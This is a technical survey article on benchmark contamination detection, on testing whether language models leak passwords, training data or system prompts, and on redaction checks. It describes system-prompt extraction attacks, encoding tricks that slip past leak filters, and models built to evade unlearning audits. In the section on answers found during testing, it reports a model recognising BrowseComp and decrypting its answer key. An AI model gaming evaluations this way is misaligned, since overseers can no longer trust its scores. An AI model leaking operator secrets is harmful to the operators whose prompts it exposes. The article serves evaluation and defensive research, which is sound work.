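Spiesberger and colleagues, who found a duplicate of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, also tested how duplicates affect benchmark scores. They split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen items), and then tested it on the original questions from both halves. A gain on the seen items alone would suggest that the model had memorized answers, while a gain on both halves would mean that it had learned something that helps with the rest of the benchmark.

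They also tested the model on a control benchmark from a related field. If the model's score rises on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalization.

The researchers made duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's murder mysteries come from a program that turns a logical outline into a story, so they generated new stories from the same outlines. For ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, they paraphrased the text, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colors with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote different Python solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Similar texts" are the closest non-duplicates in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

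| Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: new stories, same outlines | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR: similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic: all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
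| ZebraLogic: similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate added about 20 points to both halves. Memorized answers can explain very little of this, since the model did just as well on mysteries it had not trained on. The model probably learned how this generator's mysteries work. If so, training on other mysteries from the same generator would raise the score even if every duplicate of a test question were removed from the training data.

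On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered the score by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their worked answers, which another model wrote, differed too much from the test. Also, about half the benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data, so the "unseen" half was not really unseen.

The MBPP results show both memorization and broader learning. Exact copies added 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates added 7 to 9 points on each half and nearly 12 on the control, HumanEval, which is another set of short Python tasks. The semantic duplicates seem to have made the model better at short Python tasks in general.

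The other two controls are weak. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, while guessing gives about 24%. A test so hard for the model is unlikely to show a modest improvement. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help with those.

The comparison with similar texts is also limited. For MuSR, even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no comparable mysteries among them. The result therefore shows only that loosely related text doesn't raise the score. A fairer test of whether duplication is necessary would use mysteries by a different author.

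### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Because few developers would fine-tune a model only on test questions, Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed duplicates into ordinary training data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 example conversations with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen MuSR items. The rate of four duplicates per item matches their estimate that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. The table shows how many points higher these models scored than models trained on clean data, after ten passes through the data.

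| Model | Seen half | Unseen half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

Olmo 3's gain on the unseen half is the least convincing of the three. The contaminated and clean models showed no difference after five passes, and by the tenth the clean model's score had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated model finished only 5 points above the clean model's earlier score, so part of the final gap comes from the clean model's decline. The clean Qwen models improved during training, so their results don't have this problem.

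The 10 to 11 points are an estimate of how much MuSR scores would rise if MuSR had as many duplicates as MBPP. The search of Olmo 3's data found no MuSR duplicates, so the estimate doesn't imply that published MuSR scores are inflated by that much.

### Translated test questions

Training on a translated test set can also raise a model's score on the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on machine-translated test sets and tested them in English. Training repeated each test set 36 times, far more exposure than an accidental leak is likely to give. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, in percent.

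| Added training data | MMLU score | Guided prompting | N-gram accuracy | Score with easier options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.8 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 90.1 |
| English test set | 98.0 | 4.8 | 73.3 | 81.0 |
| Spanish translation | 80.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 62.8 |
| French translation | 79.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 36.5 |
| German translation | 65.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |

The gains were larger on MathQA, where the same model's score rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the language. Most of MathQA's answer options are numbers, which translation doesn't change. On ARC-Challenge the results were erratic, and training on the Korean version lowered the score by 15 points. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations are the cause.

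*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces n-gram accuracy, a check for models whose training data is secret. The tester cuts a question and its answer at five random points, gives the model the text up to each cut, and counts how often it produces exactly the next n tokens. Some text is easy to predict, so the tester repeats the check on paraphrases. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model has memorized the original wording. In one example, accuracy falls from 38.47% to 21.52%, a relative drop of 44%.

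Yao and colleagues applied the check to the answer options. Training on the English test set raised n-gram accuracy from 10% to 73%, but training on translations lowered it to between 2% and 5%. In the second case the model was trained to predict Spanish or French tokens, which doesn't help it produce the English ones. A tester who looked for high values would have judged the models trained on translations less contaminated than the original model.

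Guided prompting hides one of the answer options and asks the model to supply it. An LLM judge decides whether the reply means the same as the hidden text. This semantic criterion still failed, probably because a model can learn which answer is right without learning to write out a missing option. The method also gave the model trained on the English test set a lower score than the clean model, so translation alone can't explain the failure.

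The last column of the table shows results from a check proposed by Yao and colleagues, who replaced each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, since most of the new options are unrelated to it. A model that has memorized the answers may recognize every option as a correct answer and choose a wrong one. The clean model gained 26 points, while the contaminated ones lost between 9 and 43.

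The check can also wrongly flag a model as contaminated. Yao and colleagues suspected that Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, was contaminated on MMLU because its score rose only 1.2 points when the options were made easier. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original questions, about what guessing gives with four options. A model that can't do the test in that format will gain little from easier options, even if it has never seen the questions.

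### The Arabic study

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) repeated the experiment with Arabic and newer detectors. They fine-tuned each of four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the translated test set. English MMLU scores rose with each increase for all four models. The table compares the models trained on no Arabic questions with those trained on all of them. "Agreement" is the share of questions on which a model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French.

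| Model | MMLU, none | MMLU, all | Agreement, none | Agreement, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 17.6% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 9.0% | 49.0% |

Two detectors mostly failed to find the contamination. TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one, and checks whether the model recalls a position from the original order. Llama did so 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, after training on half of the translations. Mistral, which gained the most from the Arabic questions, never exceeded 3%. Min-K%++ flags text to which the model assigns unusually high probabilities. On MMLU it scored between 0.33 and 0.44, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it never separated the test questions from other text in the expected direction.

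Abbas and colleagues propose agreement between languages as an alternative signal, but it doesn't track score gains. Mistral's agreement rose the least. Gemma's answers agreed across languages on 85% of questions, but only 28% of its English answers were right, so it must often have given the same wrong answer in all three languages. A learned bias toward one answer position alone could produce this result.

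The study also can't separate the effect of leaked answers from that of extra practice, because models that received more Arabic questions also received more training, and the researchers held no test questions back. Keeping half of the test set out of training, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain depended on training on the specific test questions. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11 with full exposure.

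### Parallel versions of a test

A tester who didn't train the model can still compare its score on the original questions with its score on a parallel set, which may contain rewordings or newly written questions of the same kind. A model that has memorized the originals should do worse on the parallel set. But the new questions may also be harder, so the tester needs a clean model for comparison:

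corrected gap = (original − parallel) for the tested model − (original − parallel) for the clean model

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show why the correction is necessary. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower after rewording. Suppose a tested model scores 80% on the original questions and 55% on the reworded ones. Subtracting the clean models' drop leaves a gap of only about 4 points, although the raw gap of 25 would suggest heavy contamination.

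They calibrated the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the original test questions had an average corrected gap of 18.7 points, and the method flagged 75% of them. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions, but two models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

Comparing scores on original and reworded questions failed to detect models trained on reworded test questions, because these models scored 9.1 points higher on the rewordings after correction. The training became apparent when the rewordings were compared with newly written questions, on which the models scored 33 points lower after the same kind of correction. A tester should therefore use both reworded and new questions. Rewordings stay closer to the originals in difficulty, but a developer may have trained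 on rewordings too.

Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 public models on four benchmarks. The models ranked in almost the same order on reworded questions as on the originals (correlation 0.997). Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed a suspicious gap on both parallel sets, the reworded questions and the new ones. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, at 16 points on the reworded questions and 6 on the new ones.

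This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. The analysis compares each public model with the typical one in the group, so it can't detect contamination that raised every score equally. A stable ranking is consistent with such contamination, but also with hardly any contamination. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Sensitivity to wording

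A model might also fail a reworded question because its answers vary with the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but individual answers changed much more often, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On one benchmark, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy under the original wording as under a majority vote across wordings, yet the two results differed on 23% of questions.

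Contamination with the original wording can't explain why a model fails a published question but answers a paraphrase of it correctly. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may only show that the model is sensitive to wording.

This objection is strong against counting changed answers but weaker against measuring the net change in score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in their original wording and in one rewording, and 230 answers switch between right and wrong. If the original wording is no easier than the new one, about half of the switches should go each way, and chance would seldom make the two counts differ by more than 30, or 3 points of accuracy. If 150 answers went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, the 7-point drop would need another explanation.

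Contamination still isn't the only possible explanation. In Faghih and colleagues' results for GSM8K, average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Random sensitivity to wording would not move every model's score in the same direction. Shared contamination could, but so could faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check of the GSM8K paraphrases in only 92.4% of cases, and if a few percent of the paraphrases changed the question, that would be enough to account for much of the drop.

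The reference model must also be about as capable as the tested one. If awkward rewording makes a model miss a tenth of the questions it used to get right, a model that scored 90% loses 9 points and one that scored 40% loses 4. Subtracting the smaller loss from the larger gives a corrected gap of 5 points even if neither model is contaminated.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Wording Effect*, using about 20 rewordings per problem. Weak models often gained more from rewording than they lost, while strong models lost far more than they gained. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording but answered every wording correctly for only 38.2% of the problems. Part of this asymmetry arises because a model that already scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. The 38.2% is a worst-case score over many attempts, so it does not show the average drop.

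*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) interprets drops in accuracy after rewording as evidence of contamination. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by only 2.1 in history and 5.1 in mathematics. The paper links this pattern to how many questions from each field it found online, but the match is loose, since only 12.7% of questions in the professional category, which includes law, counted as contaminated. Law and ethics questions may also depend more on exact wording, which would make accuracy on them fall more after rewording.

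In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) test models on damaged questions. Several copies of a model each delete part of a question, rewrite it and add noise, and another copy answers from their combined output. They argue that this should not systematically raise scores above those on intact questions unless the fragments trigger a memory of the test. They report higher scores for several models. But Faghih and colleagues found that six of seven models gave more correct answers after writing their own paraphrases of a question, so seeing several versions can help in itself. Song and colleagues also used only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance.

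### Cheating or learning?

People disagree about whether a score is invalid when a gain clearly comes from semantic duplicates. Yao and colleagues define contamination as knowledge of the test that doesn't generalize. By that definition, the MBPP duplicates were legitimate training data, because the model also improved on HumanEval. The MuSR duplicates would count as contamination if a better control confirmed that the gain is limited to MuSR.

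As with the MBPP exercises in Olmo 3's data, whether such practice is unfair depends on what the score is meant to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that even a model trained on every common task may not be equivalent to one that can handle new kinds of problems. A benchmark score can't show the difference if the training data also covered the benchmark's tasks.

A researcher who cites MuSR as evidence of general reasoning therefore needs to know whether the gain extends to other mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing every score alongside the model's score on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model does well above chance.

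Removing the duplicates and retraining doesn't settle whether memorization raised the scores. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares training runs with and without decontamination, and scores on some benchmarks were substantially lower with it. For DROP, a reading test, decontamination removed more than 60,000 examples, including some from the benchmark's own training set. The paper acknowledges that the lower scores could mean the model had lost either memorized answers or useful practice.

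### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access can also get the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats this as a separate type of contamination, which nobody can rule out when a benchmark is released because it depends on what happens in each run. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model identified the test as BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers.

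No search of the training data, by string or by meaning, would have caught this, because the model got the answers during the test. The evidence is in the records of what the model did. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes checking these records for "unintended solutions" of all kinds. An improved check flagged 11 cases in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

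## Testing whether a system reveals a secret

A model can reveal a secret from its training data or one that its operator put in the prompt. The right matching rule depends on the kind of secret. A password can't be paraphrased, so the test must check whether a reader could recover its exact characters. A paraphrase can leak a system prompt, because a competitor who knows what the instructions require doesn't need their wording.

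### Passwords and keys

The simplest leak test searches each reply for the secret as a substring. Suppose the secret is the code 40718265.

| Reply | Contains the code? | Can a reader recover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The code is 40718265" | yes | yes |
| "4071-8265" | no | yes |
| "56281704, read backwards" | no | yes |
| "NDA3MTgyNjU=" (Base64) | no | yes, once decoded |
| "It starts with 4071", and in a later reply "It ends with 8265" | no | yes, from both replies |
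| "Yes", after the user suggests the right code | no | yes |
| "I can't say whether it's 40718265", after the same suggestion | yes | no, if every guess gets this answer |
| "The code is 40718266" | no | not quite |

Substring search misses five of the six replies that reveal the code, and it wrongly flags the refusal. Some of these errors are easy to fix by stripping punctuation, reversing the text, decoding common encodings and joining all the replies in a conversation before searching.

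The other cases need a person or a judge model to interpret the conversation. The tester can show the whole conversation to one that doesn't know the code, ask for a reconstruction, and check whether the result matches the code exactly. A judge that knew the code might read it into a vague hint. *PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a study of system prompt theft, similarly scored a reconstruction pieced together from several replies.

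The code in the last reply in the table has one wrong digit, so it won't open the lock. But a reader who knows that exactly one digit is wrong has only 8 × 9 = 72 codes to try, instead of 100 million. This is equivalent to a full leak if the lock allows unlimited attempts, but much less serious if it allows only three. For partial leaks, the number of codes left to try is therefore more informative than any similarity score. Embedding similarity is particularly unsuitable because random codes have no meaning to compare.

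Testers should also use long random secrets. A reply that mentions the year 2026 would count as a leak of the PIN 2026.

### The exposure score

When the secret is in the training data, a tester can detect memorization even if the model never outputs it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a test that uses canaries, which are invented secrets planted in the training data:

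1. Choose a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ___", and fill the blank at random.
2. Add the sentence to the training data a chosen number of times and train the model.
3. Calculate the probability that the model gives to this sentence and to every other way of filling the blank.
4. Rank the sentences from most to least probable.

If R is the set of possible fillings, the canary's exposure is

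exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary ranked first has an exposure of 29.9, and one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. In one experiment with a small model, the planted number 281265017 ranked first. The second-ranked number differed from it by a single digit and was about a fifteenth as probable.

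Exposure is −log₂ of the conformal p-value described earlier. Here the p-value is rank / |R|, with all the other fillings as controls. These controls are fair because the tester filled the blank at random. A canary that was never in the training data has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an exposure of 10.

Scoring a billion candidates takes too long for large models, so a tester can use a random sample. If 25 of 100,000 sampled numbers are at least as probable as the canary, its exposure is about log₂(4,000), or 12. If none are, the tester can conclude only that the exposure is probably above 15. Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled scores.

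Exposure values are comparable only for sets of the same size, because the size of the set limits the maximum exposure. For a four-digit PIN, the maximum is 13.3. A high exposure doesn't mean that the model will output the secret. In the experiment above, the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would never have produced a number that begins with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore reports exposure and recovery separately. Exposure can detect slight memorization even when the generated replies show no sign of it.

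Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which means that it ranked in the top thousandth of the candidates. They describe this canary as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, which the score does not show.

### Repetition and extraction

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) measured how many times a secret must appear in fine-tuning data before a model will output it. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that came before each secret and counted a success if the exact address or number appeared anywhere in the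 output.

| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.9% | 88.1% | not given | not given |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | not given |
| Gemma 3 1B | near 0% | near 0% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | not given | not given | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each level of repetition used different details, so some groups could have been easier to memorize than others. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 details at several levels of repetition. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50. The 0% result with one copy also shows that the model couldn't guess these details from the surrounding text.

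Exposure was a poor guide to which details would leak. In pairs of one detail that a model had output and one that it hadn't, the first had the higher exposure about 69% of the time. For a membership score, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. In a separate audit with other training settings, the same score distinguished training details from unseen ones almost perfectly for several models. Testers who want to know which secrets users could obtain therefore have to try to extract them.

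### What a privacy guarantee rules out

Noor and colleagues also trained the models with differential privacy. This limits each example's influence on the model and adds random noise, so that including or omitting any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε. With ε = 5, they recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts. But the models became less useful. For example, Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%.

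*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) explains why neither differential privacy nor a low membership score necessarily prevents extraction. Both concern how much training raised the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how probable the text is afterwards. Suppose training raises the probability of a well-known sentence from 20% to 25%. This change is hard to detect, but a user will get the sentence in about one attempt out of four. If training instead raises the probability of a random nine-digit number a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, a user still needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing the number.

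This distinction helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether membership scores predict extraction. In tests on a fine-tuned GPT-2, Liu, Evans and Xiong found that scores based on the model's raw probabilities were more strongly related to extraction than scores that correct for how predictable the text is. They propose measuring extraction risk by the expected number of attempts needed to extract a passage. If the most easily extracted passage has a one-in-a-million chance of being extracted per attempt, the system's protection is about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Their estimate assumes an attacker who knows the preceding text and uses the best possible sampling settings, so ordinary users would need more attempts.

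A privacy guarantee does limit extraction if the secret is hard enough to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculate how hard it has to be. Let H be the secret's min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. An attacker with m guesses has a chance of success of at most τ (for τ up to 50%) if

H ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m / τ)

With ε = 5, one guess and a limit of 1%, the secret must have at least 7.2 + 6.6 = 13.8 bits. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, which is slightly too few, but a five-digit PIN has enough, with 16.6.

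Repetition weakens the guarantee. If the secret occurs in k examples, the first term is k times as large, so 50 copies would require about 367 bits, or a random number of more than 110 digits, which is far longer than any phone number. The formula also applies only to the simplest form of differential privacy, and Noor and colleagues used a slightly weaker one. The guarantee therefore can't explain why they recovered nothing at 50 copies. In practice, the noise protected those details better than the theory guarantees, at least against the attacks they tried.

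Guessable canaries can also cause the opposite error, making a valid privacy guarantee look violated. In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with four guesses recovered a canary 41% of the time from a system with a valid guarantee of ε = 1, but guessing the four most likely values without the system would have succeeded 36% of the time. The same system revealed a harder canary, with 10 bits of min-entropy, only 1% of the time.

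Che and colleagues also built models that revealed a secret word for word in a context that standard audits didn't examine. An unlearning check classified the content as forgotten, although the models still produced the secret in 81% to 100% of attempts in that context. Building these models required control over training, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models hide secrets this way. But an auditor who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on a membership or unlearning check alone.

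### Measuring how much of a system prompt leaked

Suppose a shop's chatbot has the instruction "Never offer refunds above 50 dollars without a manager's approval" and tells a customer, "I can refund up to 50 dollars; anything more needs a manager". The customer now knows the rule, but the two sentences share only three words in the same order ("50", "dollars", "a"). Their ROUGE-L F1 is 6/22, or 0.27.

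In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored the same attacks in four ways, comparing the attacker's reconstruction with the system prompt by substring match, exact match, embedding similarity and ROUGE-L. AdvGuard, their proposed defense, blocks suspicious series of requests. These are the results for one attack on Llama 3.2.

| Defense | Substring match | Exact match | Embedding similarity | ROUGE-L |
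| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reminders around the user's message | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Filter that removes prompt text from replies | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Rewriting the prompt to make it harder to extract | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| AdvGuard | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The filter stopped 97% of the leaks as measured by exact match, but the other two scores suggest that a lot of the content still leaked. In general, a filter that looks for the prompt's sentences can't detect a copy that the model has transformed, even if the attacker can easily turn it back into the original.

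However, the first two columns give the share of prompts that leaked completely, while the last two give average scores over all prompts. An average of 0.54 could mean that about half of every prompt leaked, or that nearly all of some prompts leaked and little of the others. Publishing the distribution of scores would show which.

The low scores in the bottom rows are also hard to interpret without knowing what a reply would score if the model had never received the prompt. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) measured this baseline in *PromptKeeper*. They attacked a Llama 3.1 8B model that used real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, and scored the replies on a scale where an identical text gets 100. Word F1 counts shared tokens in any order.

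| Setting | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Word F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model never received the prompt | 73.2 | 0.3 | 12.6 |
| Prompt present, no defense | 91.0 | 31.0 | 56.3 |
| Replies too similar to the prompt replaced | 78.7 | 8.1 | 25.7 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 1.2 | 13.2 |

A cosine similarity of 73 therefore corresponds to no leak. In the third row, the defense replaces any reply whose embedding is too close to that of the prompt. Its cosine similarity is 78.7 and its BLEU is 8.1, but the measures largely agree once the baseline is subtracted. The defense left 31% of the undefended leak by cosine similarity, 25% by BLEU and 30% by word F1. It let so much through partly because its embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so a French translation of the prompt could pass as safe.

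Jiang and colleagues also used a method that reconstructs the prompt from a chatbot's answers to harmless questions about what it does. The reconstructions had a BLEU score of only 5.4 against the real prompts, but a cosine similarity of 90.9, almost the same as for the direct attacks. The baseline was also higher, at 83.0, probably because the method always produces text that reads like a system prompt. The gain over the baseline was 7.9 points, compared with 17.8 for the direct attacks, so the answers revealed some of the prompt's meaning but almost none of its wording.

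### Testing whether a reply depends on the secret

PromptKeeper, which dates from December 2024, doesn't compare the reply with the prompt. It estimates whether the reply is more typical of a model that has the prompt or of one that doesn't. Ideally, a tester would calculate the ratio

Λ = probability of the reply with the prompt / probability of the reply without it

and treat a high value as a leak. Jiang and colleagues simplify this by reducing each reply to a single number M, the average log-probability of its tokens according to the model that has the prompt. They calculate M for many replies that the model wrote with the prompt and many that it wrote without it, and fit a curve to each group. For a new reply, Λ is the height of the first curve at M divided by the height of the second.

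Suppose M averages −0.5 for replies written with the prompt and −1.1 for replies written without it, and is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 0.2. A reply with M = −0.7 is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second, so Λ is about 4.5. A reply with M = −0.9 has a Λ of about 0.22.

The cutoff depends on which error matters more. Jiang and colleagues set it so that a reply that depends on the prompt has a 5% chance of passing. In the example, the cutoff is M = −0.83, so the test flags the first reply and passes the second. At this cutoff, the test wrongly flags about 9% of replies written without the prompt.

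The advantage of this approach is that it needs no list of encodings and no similarity threshold. It relies on several assumptions, though:

- The average log-probability captures the relevant differences between replies.
- The model doesn't already know what the prompt contains.
- The questions used for calibration resemble real ones and don't contain information from the prompt.

The first assumption fails for a short secret in a long reply. If a 10-token key appears in a 200-token answer and the log-probability of each of the key's tokens rises by 1, M rises by only 0.05, a quarter of a standard deviation in the example. The test is therefore suitable for system prompts but not for short secrets such as passwords.

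The test also can't distinguish a reply that reveals the prompt from one that merely follows it. Jiang and colleagues calibrate the test on ordinary replies written with the prompt. If it passes only 5% of such replies, it flags the other 95%, most of them presumably harmless. Flagging that many is hard to reconcile with their finding that the protected model still followed its instructions well, which suggests that the error rate in use differs from the nominal 5%.

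The test also requires a new calibration for every prompt and access to token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Jiang and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

PromptKeeper replaces each reply it flags with one written under a harmless dummy prompt instead of refusing. Refusals can also leak a secret. In one demonstration, a service with a secret word limit blocked only the replies that mentioned numbers close to the true limit, so the pattern of blocked replies revealed the limit. A leak test should therefore treat refusals as part of the output.

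### Separate tests for wording and meaning

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that seek the protected text word for word and attacks that seek only its content. Its system, LeakGauge (August 2026), examines a request before the model answers. LeakGauge adds a short text after the request, records the probability the model assigns to each token of that text, and uses a small classifier to turn these probabilities into a risk score. The paper compares two versions of the added text. The exact version is the opening of the protected content, and the behavior version is a general statement that the model will now disclose its prompt.

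The table shows how well each version separated attacks from harmless requests when both the attacks and the protected content were new. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on | Exact | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-for-word attacks | Attacks on meaning | 0.829 | 0.939 |
| Attacks on meaning | Attacks on meaning | 0.880 | 0.995 |

The exact version was worse at recognizing attacks on meaning, even after training on them. It also did worse when Zhang and colleagues translated the protected content. For Llama 3.1 8B, the exact version's score fell from 0.923 in English to 0.647 in Japanese, while the behavior version stayed above 0.95 in all six languages. This comparison disadvantages the exact version, which kept using the English opening with the translated content.

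These scores measure how well LeakGauge detects an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A leak test has to score the replies. It should also report word-for-word and semantic attacks separately, because a defense can stop word-for-word attacks but miss semantic ones.

### Partial leaks and useful answers

A test that scores one reply at a time can miss unfamiliar encodings, and it can also miss information that accumulates over a conversation. An eight-digit code has 26.6 bits of information, so 27 truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, even though none of them contains a digit.

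A tester should therefore score the conversation as a whole. Nayan and colleagues found that looking across requests also helps detect extraction attempts. In long conversations, a detector that examined each request separately caught 69% of attempts, while one that also used the similarities between requests caught all of them. But they point out that a low measured leak rate doesn't prove that a system is confidential. An attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, which their tests didn't cover.

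Any answer that follows a system prompt's instructions reveals something about them, much as a text can reveal personal details that it never states. Better matching can't solve this problem. The shop's customer needs to know about the 50-dollar limit, and a chatbot that hid it would be less useful. Jiang and colleagues note that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model.

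The tester has to decide in advance which parts of the prompt are confidential and have a judge check whether each one was revealed. Suppose a prompt contains 12 instructions, three of them confidential, and a conversation reveals only two of those three. A score for the whole prompt would put the leak at 17%, even though two thirds of the confidential instructions have leaked. Passwords and keys are easier to protect, because the operator can keep them out of the prompt and let a separate program use them on the model's behalf.

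## Checking whether redacted text still reveals personal details

A leak test for a password starts from a known secret. Medical notes and chat logs are harder to protect, because almost any detail could help a reader work out who they describe. Hospitals, companies and researchers therefore redact such text before they share it or train a model on it, and then test whether it still reveals personal details.

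### Counting the identifiers that remain

The usual check is a verbatim one, in which the tester lists the identifiers in each document, such as names, dates and phone numbers, runs the redaction tool, and counts how many remain. For US medical records, the list typically comes from the Safe Harbor method in HIPAA, the health privacy law. This check exposes tools that miss many identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

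But a tool can pass this check and leave the person identifiable. Take this invented note:

"Anna Keller, 52, of Port Ellis, was seen on March 14. She is a harbor pilot and the only woman on the crew. She fell from a boarding ladder the week after her twin sister became mayor. She has drunk a bottle of wine a night since her divorce."

Suppose the tool masks all four listed identifiers (name, age, town and date). Anyone from the area would still recognize the mayor's twin, and would now know about her drinking. Rewording doesn't help much either. The sentence "A woman who guides ships into port was injured climbing aboard, days after her twin won the town's top office" shares no run of four words with the note, but it still identifies the same person.

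Redacting a longer list of identifiers wouldn't ensure that the text reveals no personal details. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write a specification for removing private information from free text, because what is private depends on context.

### Scoring what a record reveals

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measure how much someone who already knows a little about a person could learn from the redacted data. Their test has four steps:

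1. A language model splits each original record into claims, each containing one piece of information.
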